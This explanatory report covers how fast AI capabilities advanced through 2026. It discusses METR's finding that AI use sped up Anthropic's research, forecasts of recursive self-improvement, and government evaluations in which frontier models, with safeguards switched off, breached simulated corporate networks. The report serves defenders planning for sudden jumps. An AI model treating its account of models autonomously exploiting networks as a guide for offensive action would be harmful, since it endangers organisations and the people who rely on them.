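
Neither shows a stall. The index has kept rising since 2024, at about 14 points a year in an Epoch AI update with data to September 2026, so over the long run it shows one change of slope rather than alternating plateaus and leaps. That change may have included a sudden jump. Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve, and the best overall fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models. The second line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Some smoothly accelerating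 curves fit nearly as well but lead to very different forecasts.

Progress on one measure in that analysis, the machine learning benchmark WeirdML, did not speed up. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers had not trained their models for those conditions, which may be why progress stayed steady, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

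### Could anyone have called the change in 2024?

The index is too imprecise to reveal a change in slope quickly. In the six months after April 2024, it would have risen 4 points on the old trend and 7.5 on the new one. That gap of 3.5 points is hard to distinguish from error in measuring a single model. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, scored 154, with a confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4. The gap would have taken about a year to reach 7 points, which is enough to stand out.

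The actual delay was about that long. Epoch AI now dates the speed-up to April 2024. Reports of a plateau appeared in late 2024, when, by that dating, the frontier had already been speeding up for half a year. Kwa and colleagues raised the possibility of a speed-up in March 2025, eleven months after Epoch AI's date, and the tests with eight curves followed in April 2026.

Epoch AI judged its curves by how well they predicted results it had held back, which is the right test for a forecasting method. But the pair of lines that predicted best includes a part that nobody could have drawn before the first reasoning model existed. OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 gave outsiders better warning than any trend line, because it showed that a new method worked and on which subjects.

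### A second acceleration, seen from inside one company

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

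METR itself would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the comparison. Readers can't settle these points because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors.

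Outsiders saw a different pattern from the one inside Anthropic. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), concedes that the public models alone fit a single step at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's unreleased models from the summer and autumn make the slope look steeper. When dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data quite well. Over the following year, a slope of 1.9 times the old one would add only about three months' more progress, at the old pace, than a slope of 1.63 times. On both readings, Anthropic is going much faster than before.

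The acceleration may also have other causes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. He cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. This can be compatible with METR's finding on training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff and experiments. METR's estimate that AI accounts for around 80% of the acceleration is therefore the least certain of its main figures.

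If the estimate is right, it makes forecasting harder. At 1.3 times the historical pace, Anthropic would make 2.6 years' worth of progress in the next two years, and at 1.9 times it would make 3.8. But if AI is causing the speed-up, better AI should increase it further. If the pace starts at 1.9 times and rises by a factor of 1.9 every year, Anthropic would make 7.7 years' worth of progress in those two years. If it starts at three times and triples every year, Anthropic would make almost 22. METR's range for the present speed therefore allows forecasts for 2028 that differ by a factor of eight, even if forecasters agree on which benchmarks matter.

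### Slower progress on real work

Agents look less capable in records of real work than index scores suggest. Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how often agents complete tasks that the companies' own researchers give them. Agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, by his adjusted figure, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Converting index scores into METR-style horizons gives lengths 41 and 33 times as long.

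METR expected part of this gap. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people it timed had never seen the material. Someone who already knows a program may fix it in a tenth of the time, so the same job counts as a much shorter task inside a company than in METR's set.

If the gap stays constant, it delays progress but doesn't stop it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which means a delay of about 20 months if real tasks follow the four-month doubling trend. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

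OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, also contains figures that rose faster. Between March and October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The two sets of figures are compatible because success falls gradually as tasks get longer, as it did in the office work that Mertens and colleagues studied. An agent can complete nearly half of the three-hour tasks and still fail one in five of those that take a quarter of an hour. Progress will therefore look slower to someone who needs reliable work than to someone who can discard failures.

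The average also combines very different success rates for different kinds of research work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them.

### How forecasts have fared

Forecasters have badly underestimated progress on some benchmarks. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Their median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and they expected about 50% in 2025. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% at the end of June 2022.

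The Forecasting Research Institute got similar results in a tournament it ran that summer. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on earlier questions, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The tournament's AI experts thought it more likely, but still gave it only 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

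Forecasts often change only after an advance has been announced. In April 2022, the median date for "weakly general" AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved from about 2042 to the early 2030s within weeks of several impressive model announcements. A planner relying on the site that March would have had no warning of the change.

Others have expected too much progress. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a co-creator of AlexNet, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Radiologists were still in demand a decade later.

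*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shows how much a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on when someone checks it. The scenario had models scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. In tdo's LessWrong thread, one commenter noted that the best score was only 75%. The benchmark's faulty tests made the 85% target harder to reach than it looked. Another commenter said the scenario's curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had managed only 25 minutes, and couldn't see how any model would reach four hours that year.

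None did, but Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, according to Naam's figures. A forecast that had looked almost tenfold too high in August turned out to be a few months early. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the numerical ones was about two-thirds as fast as it had forecast.

The METR report then reversed the verdict. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that the AI Futures Project concluded AI-driven acceleration was running five months ahead of the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had put the chance of benchmarks speeding up as they did at about 4%. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Naam, however, holds that the same scenario overstates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. These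 assessments can all be accurate, since one concerns the speed of research at Anthropic and another concerns the reliability of agents on everyday jobs.

Not everyone who saw the report changed their views as much. Thezvi puts the chance of such an AI arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks people who changed their minds in November had ignored months of public statements from the companies. But people close to the evidence had been surprised too. Thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

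The forecast shifted by three years after one document, so the previous date of 2030 must have rested on assumptions that one company's private data could overturn. Defenders who tie a plan to the new date face the same risk, because new data could move it earlier or later.

### Why scaling laws don't predict new methods

AI developers have one forecasting tool that works very well, the scaling law. This is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text and compute used to train it. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss before training finished, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute.

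The prediction works because only the scale changes. A new method changes the formula itself, and small runs can't reveal a method that nobody has tried. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to old and new designs show the size of the error. At 10¹⁷ operations, about the upper limit of their experiments, the LSTM curve gives a loss of 4.78, which an analyst in 2016 could have predicted correctly for a large LSTM. The transformer reaches 4.16 with the same compute, and the LSTM would have needed about 37 times as much to match it.

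Predicting loss is also different from predicting what a model can do. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success on a selection of programming problems from training runs that used a thousandth of the compute, but said that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one task, scores had fallen as models grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. Reasoning models further weakened the link between loss and ability by raising scores without more pre-training.

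A fitted law therefore helps a planner estimate how much a known method will improve with more compute, but it can't show whether a different method will make that estimate irrelevant.

### Five predictions about the next jump

Paul Christiano, who led early alignment research at OpenAI, has long held that progress towards very powerful AI will be continuous. He expects that before anyone builds a world-changing system, somebody will have built a slightly worse version that people are already making money from. In 2018 he made this view testable by predicting that world economic output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. If he is right, defenders should see weaker versions of each threat in use before the strongest ones arrive.

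Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the economy to look fairly ordinary until AI crosses a threshold, and then AI may improve itself far beyond human ability very quickly. He points to human evolution, in which brains only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's produced technology chimpanzees don't have in any form. On this view, earlier systems may give little warning because they lack whatever makes the final one dangerous.

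Yudkowsky and Christiano found a small question on which their forecasts differed. Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 above 16%, and Christiano put it below 8%. AI did win gold, which favours Yudkowsky's view, but only by a factor of about two, and a quick gain in one kind of mathematics is compatible with either theory.

Continuous progress can be fast. Mother Jones reports that in November 2026 Christiano said there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Most people in the same community still thought such extreme risks were more likely to be a few years away. His change of mind shows that we can no longer infer much about dates from someone's view on continuity. If research keeps getting faster without any single leap, weaker versions of a threat may come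 only weeks before stronger ones.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain as a guide to future AI, argued in 2025 that the most dangerous systems will come from a new kind of learning algorithm that resembles the brain's more than a language model does. He thinks the algorithm will need very little research to go from seeming unimportant to exceeding human ability, and that it won't need an enormous data centre. Only Byrnes's view implies that chip purchases, language model benchmarks and METR's horizons could all show nothing unusual just before the jump. That also makes his view hard to test. His best historical support is the long period when neural networks existed but seemed unpromising, though AlexNet, when it came, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend.

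Yann LeCun, who built the digit-reading network at Bell Laboratories in 1989, also expects the next advance to come from a different design. He argues that language models can't plan or understand the physical world well enough to reach human-level intelligence, and he favours networks that learn to predict what will happen in an abstract picture of the world. His view comes closest to the pattern that Zhuo and colleagues describe, in which the leading method stalls until a new architecture replaces it. The two-minute horizon for making coffee fits this view. He argued earlier that small errors must accumulate until a long answer goes wrong, but reasoning models often notice and correct their mistakes. LeCun expects the replacement to take years of gradual work, so he doesn't share Byrnes's worry about a sudden leap.

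The philosopher Toby Ord predicts slower progress from about 2027 because scaling up reinforcement learning is becoming more expensive. When it took perhaps 5% of a training budget, developers could use ten times as much and increase total spending by only about half. Once it takes half the budget, another tenfold increase raises total spending more than fivefold. Ord also estimates that reinforcement learning is so inefficient that a gain comparable to a new GPT generation would require something like a million times more of it. If he is right, the index's growth should slow towards its old rate of 8 points a year while spending continues to rise. METR saw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic for the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

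A defender could not tell from a slowdown in 2027 alone whether Ord or LeCun was right, or whether Byrnes's algorithm was about to appear. If Ord was right, more computing power would still help, though at a rising price, whereas if LeCun was right, it would not. The defender could distinguish these two cases by checking whether larger training runs still brought the expected gains, but the results would not rule out Byrnes's algorithm appearing soon.

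The *International AI Safety Report*, written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty governments, does not choose between these views. Its first full edition, in January 2025, said that progress over the coming months and years could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. The February 2026 edition gave a similarly wide range for the period to 2030. Progress might level off because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up AI research. The report added that existing trends were consistent with continued improvement. Nine months later, METR reported that this acceleration had probably begun at one company, based on evidence that most of the report's experts could not examine.

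## How suddenly did AI's cyber capabilities rise in 2026, and how did defenders fare?

Outsiders can check AI's hacking ability more easily than the pace of research inside Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests models from several companies, often before their release, and publishes many of the results. In those results, hacking ability was already growing fast in 2025 and then rose well above its trend in April 2026. Some defenders got the new technology before most attackers did, and public records of software flaws offer early but incomplete evidence of how they used it.

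### Doubling times before April 2026

AISI measures hacking ability with a time horizon, as METR does for software work. The tasks are self-contained exercises in which a model must find and exploit a weakness. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says the institute timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

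In November 2025, AISI estimated that the frontier horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes at the first rate and 94 minutes at the second. Leaving out any single model moves the later estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A planner who relied on the November figure would have badly underestimated the growth rate by February, before anyone had reported a jump.

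Other researchers found a similar pace. In June 2025, Peters used five benchmarks to estimate a doubling time of about five months (*Extending cyber task horizons*, 2025). Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

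Their estimates of the horizon itself are much harder to compare. Peters gave the best models of mid-2025 a 50% horizon of six minutes, while Lyptus gave the best models of early 2026 about three hours. A thirtyfold rise in about eight months would mean a doubling every seven weeks, far faster than either measured. Most of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from the tasks and testing conditions, because Peters allowed each model only one attempt.

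AI has also improved steadily in competitions against people. For *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three "capture the flag" contests, where teams solve newly written security puzzles. In the hardest, it came 25th of 368 active teams, between teams then ranked third and seventh in the world. The researchers pasted in the problems and sometimes showed the model its error messages, so it was not working alone. Even so, these results gave no sign in late 2025 that progress had stalled.

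### What changed in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically to hack. The hacking ability came with better reasoning about code and greater independence. AI Impacts' data on product features would lead us to expect jumps in this kind of by-product.

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of its ten attempts. The change from never to three in ten partly reflects all-or-nothing scoring, since the average number of steps rose by only 38%. A 38% rise is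 still large for the two months between the models.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. Two equally good models that each finish about half their attempts on average would differ by three or more over ten attempts about a quarter of the time, so this increase alone is weak evidence of improvement. The newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that the earlier version had never finished, in three of ten attempts. AISI concludes that ability can jump between versions of the same model, without a new release. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same spring, finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

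These networks had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI took the April result to show that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

The time horizons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the eight-month trend and the 4.7-month trend, but we can't tell by how much. Only six tasks in the suite take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too after AISI removed the token limit. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon, so it could not say whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

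### A jump, but not after a stall

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates the size of the jump by combining about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index, using the same method as Epoch's general capabilities index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

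By AI Impacts' formula, seven months is a discontinuity of 0.6 years, far below the ten years it calls substantial. But the faster progress is, the more capabilities improve in seven months. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of 2.8 in that time. For the hospital group that needs eighteen months to replace its servers, seven months is more than a third of the time it needs.

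Some people thought the jump was exaggerated because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had similar scores. Epoch AI traces much of this disagreement to differences between two versions of Mythos Preview. The early version was close to GPT-5.5, while the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the benchmarks first used to compare the models were also nearly saturated. In *The AI Security Landscape*, however, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, praises both models' performance but maintains that frontier capabilities "remain on trend".

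Three months, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, would be a modest deviation from a steep trend, so the two views are closer than they sound. But I find it hard to call April ordinary, because in July AISI described the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began.

Nobody has produced evidence of a stall beforehand, so the episode fits the sudden advance that Zhuo and colleagues describe but not the apparent stagnation before it. It also shows a weakness in their advice against counting on a stall, because in April 2026 a plan that assumed progress would stay on trend would have been too slow as well.

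### From High to Critical

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts models by how much harm they could do. A model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

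OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber capability when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes this as a precaution. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, Critical. On 1 September, about seven months after the GPT-5.3-Codex launch, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

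These dates are a poor measure of how quickly capabilities rose. A company applies a precautionary label when it cannot rule out a capability, so the model's actual abilities may be well below the label's threshold. Two nearly identical models can also fall on opposite sides of a threshold. OpenAI judges its own models, so the classifications needed an independent check, and AISI provided a partial one in December.

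AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a new simulated network with much stronger protection than The Last Ones. AISI built it with a security company and did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, helped review the design. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. A technical fault cut one other GPT-6 Astra run short.

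The newer model was also cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, a thousand runs would cost $168,000. This supports Zhuo and colleagues' economic argument, at least for unmonitored networks.

Sol's complete failure and Astra's complete success look like a very abrupt change, but the published scores don't show how close Sol came. The conditions also favoured the attacker:

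- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which would normally refuse such requests.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion.
- One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though no login details.

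The last of these means that the test provides little evidence about breaking in from outside. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he does think the change is large, and titled his NCSC post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

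Help Net Security notes that AISI expected better supporting software, bigger budgets or a human guide to improve the results. AISI also had trouble keeping up with the models. It spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy test, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow.

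### Project Glasswing

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic itself, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and pledged $4 million to open-source security groups. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access at launch. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations followed on 2 June.

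The partners soon published many more flaws. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations and found 142% more in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. The increase could reflect a better model, or a lot of money spent on searching. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview was clearly much better than its predecessors at exploiting flaws, but is less sure that it was much better at finding them on a fixed budget.

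The maintainers of curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, had already searched their code with other AI tools. When they tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite human researchers. Both reports could be right if earlier tools had left few flaws to find in curl but many in other software.

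### Companies with the model and companies without it

Separating the effect of access from the general rise requires a comparison with companies that could not get the model. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, uses Chinese companies, which could not join Glasswing because Anthropic's terms already barred companies under Chinese or Russian control. The paper compares 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026.

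The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change at the Glasswing firms after they got access and subtracts the change at the Chinese firms over the same months. Permanent differences between the two groups cancel out, as does anything that affects both equally. The remainder is the estimated effect of access, provided the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate.

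By this measure, access raised disclosures by about 120%, adding 36 flaws per firm per month to a previous average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that can do the most damage, rose by about 150%. Flaws that require an understanding of what the software is supposed to do rose about as much as errors that an automatic check can easily confirm.

The paper's summary mentions Russian firms, but adding them leaves the estimate unchanged. Only nine have usable records, and those nine account for ten flaws in the whole period.

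The Chinese firms are an awkward comparison group. They averaged only 0.6 disclosures a month before the launch, and five companies, mostly makers of routers and other hardware, account for about two-thirds of the group's flaws. Chinese law also requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they may share abroad. Reassuringly, Mosk finds no sign that these rules or their enforcement changed in 2026, and no effect when the analysis is rerun with a pretend launch date one year earlier.

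The size difference could also distort the result through the way Mosk measures disclosures. The main analysis uses the logarithm of one plus the number of flaws, to include months with no flaws. Suppose disclosures doubled everywhere, from 29 to 58 at a Glasswing firm and from one to two at a Chinese firm. The measure would rise by 0.68 at the first and 0.41 at the second, so access would appear to have a 31% effect when it had none. Mosk's other estimates suggest that this doesn't explain the result. A method that uses the raw counts gives a larger effect, roughly a tripling, and limiting the comparison to 27 named Chinese technology firms, which are bigger, still gives an effect of about 90%.

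The estimated rise is only about 40% when the comparison is with 26 large firms from outside China, such as banks, chip makers and security companies. By one of Mosk's two tests, that could be chance. This comparison stops in May, when the effect was still building up, because some of the 26 may have joined in June. The gap with Chinese firms, measured from February, was also just 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second, so the shorter period probably explains much of the difference between 40% and 120%. Some of the 26 could also have been among the unnamed organisations that received the model in April, in which case 40% is too low.

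### Who found the extra flaws?

Some of the 120% increase may have come from newcomers using publicly available AI on popular software, and so would have happened without Glasswing. If Mythos Preview caused the increase, the companies' own security teams should have found most of the additional flaws, because outside researchers did not have the model. Those teams found about 32 a month per firm, up from four, but that accounts for only a third of the rise, or two-fifths on a looser count. Reports from outside researchers to these firms roughly tripled, mostly because of people with no credited finds in 2024.

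Mosk also found that outside researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in other companies' code outside China. The finding covers people who were already active in 2024 and does not mean that the firms received half as many outside reports. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on these firms' code, the drop was about one flaw per researcher every two years. Part of it may also continue a decline that began in 2025.

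Mosk infers that established researchers moved to code that the companies' own AI had not searched. If so, the model indirectly gave some protection to software makers that did not have it.

### What a count of disclosures leaves out

A disclosure shows that somebody found a flaw, confirmed it and decided to publish it, but not how many flaws remain. Suppose a program has 10,000 hidden flaws, and its maker doubles its fixes from 250 a year to 500. After a year, one of the original flaws, found at random by an attacker, would still have a 95% chance of being open, compared with 97.5% at the old rate. If the program had only 600 hidden flaws, the same 500 fixes would remove most of the danger.

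Glasswing firms had also found far more flaws than they had disclosed. Anthropic reported that its partners found over 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them undisclosed. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months.

Repairs did not slow down, at least for the flaws that companies disclosed. Mosk used the records of the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers and notes when they issue a fix. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Teams that maintain versions of the Linux operating system also kept up, shipping fixes a median of one day after a flaw became public.

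The Glasswing firms were already slow to fix flaws before they had Mythos Preview. They typically took around 109 days to fix one that the Zero Day Initiative reported to them, and they fixed only 28% within 90 days. The new model greatly increased the number of flaws they found but did not clearly shorten the time each one stayed open.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term. AI can reduce the time and steps attackers need to find and exploit flaws. Defenders' work is harder to speed up because they have to check alerts, coordinate teams and maintain systems across a whole organisation. The report says defenders could gain the advantage over a longer period, because they can see inside their own systems and search them continuously.

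### What attackers did

Attackers do not seem to have used the additional flaws. The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, relative to Chinese firms. However, the number of exploited flaws did not change measurably relative to the 26 other large firms. If attackers exploit six of 400 published flaws in one month and six of 800 in another, the share halves even though they are just as successful.

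Mosk calls the fall in the share only suggestive. Exploitation is rare enough that a moderate rise or fall might not show in the counts. Attackers had also probably developed, before April, many of the exploits they used that summer, so any benefit from finding flaws first would take time to appear. The comparisons also cover only flaws that were public by the end of August 2026.

According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. Attackers were connecting AI models to ordinary hacking tools so the models could plan steps, look at the results and try again. Some attacks caused outages or gave intruders a foothold. Attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the weaknesses were not new, and the tools did not let attackers do anything previously beyond an ordinary criminal.

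In late November, an attack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and the prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled it. Investigators had not yet confirmed this or named the tools. The Jakarta Post mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission.

Most intrusions still began in familiar ways. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to the end of August, 80 of them nationally significant. These figures exclude the autumn. At large organisations, 88% of incidents started with phishing, misused accounts, or weaknesses in public-facing applications or remote access services. This is what we would expect if AI had mainly made existing methods easier to use. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat*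 (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to change attackers' speed, scale and efficiency more than their goals.

None of this shows that criminals had a model as good as Mythos Preview, but keeping it from them was only a temporary measure. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for earlier models. If the newer gap also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. It may have taken longer because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, but AISI's comparison does not establish whether it did.

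After the December test, Haigh advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Often they can't, because no fix exists yet. Mosk cites a 2026 study by Jibunoh and colleagues of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. It found that these flaws stay unpatched for a median of nine days and an average of 34 after the attack is detected. Each organisation then has to install the fix, and Mosk's data do not cover how long that takes.

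## How should defenders prepare for a jump whose date they do not know?

The argument that Zhuo and colleagues make for preparing early comes down to five steps.

1. AI progress may stall.
2. Apparent stalls have ended in rapid advances before.
3. If a stall ends suddenly, it will catch out anyone whose security plan relied on it.
4. Even without further breakthroughs, existing AI strains current defences.
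5. Defenders should therefore prepare for stronger attackers before those attackers exist.

History shows only that some stalls end in sudden jumps. That is enough reason for defenders to prepare, because a hospital that would lose its patient records if it guessed wrong can't ignore a one-in-five chance of a jump.

The larger gap in Zhuo and colleagues' argument is that a plan which could fail may still be the best one available, because every alternative has drawbacks. They also need to show that defences take longer to build than a jump takes to arrive, and that preparing early costs less than the harm it prevents. Few people who have replaced a hospital's computers would dispute the first claim, but the second is true of only some defensive measures.

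### What unevenness adds

Starting early would make sense even if AI progress were perfectly smooth. Before the April jump, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a defence that takes a year to build will face much stronger attackers by the time it is ready. Also, if existing AI already strains defences, some repairs are overdue whatever happens next.

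The history of AI progress affects how much a defender can rely on warning. If progress is smooth, a hospital group can agree to start replacing its servers when AI reaches a third of the dangerous level, and trust that this will happen well before the danger arrives. But if AI jumps from a quarter of the dangerous level straight to that level, the group gets its signal to start on the day the danger arrives.

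A quiet year is also less reassuring if stalls sometimes end in jumps. It still counts for something, because some flat benchmarks stay flat.

### Twelve months of lead time

Lead time is how long a defence takes to put in place once someone has decided to build it. If attackers' ability doubles at a steady rate, it grows in that time by a factor of

2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

With a lead time of 12 months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, the factor is 2^2.55, or about 5.9. A sudden jump of two doublings multiplies this by four, to about 23. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months. At this doubling time, seven months is about one and a half doublings. Two doublings equal 9.4 months of growth, which is within Epoch AI's range.

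| Lead time | Growth without a jump | Growth with a jump of two doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 6 months | 2.4-fold | 9.7-fold |
| 12 months | 5.9-fold | 23-fold |
| 18 months | 14-fold | 57-fold |

A defender who can act within a month faces less growth in AI capabilities during that time, even if a jump occurs, than a defender who needs a year faces without a jump. Nobody knows when the next jump will come, so it is often more useful to shorten the lead time than to try to forecast the jump.

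These factors describe the length of task that AI can complete, and harm need not grow in proportion. A 23-fold longer task horizon might allow no new attacks on a network whose weaknesses were all easy to exploit already, or it might let attackers break into a network that had been safe for years.

### When is it worth being early?

Let c be the extra cost of having a defence ready a year sooner. It includes interest on the money, disruption, and the risk of buying something that soon goes out of date. Let L be the cost of an attack that the defence would stop, and p the chance of such an attack during that year. Acting early is worthwhile if

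c < p × L

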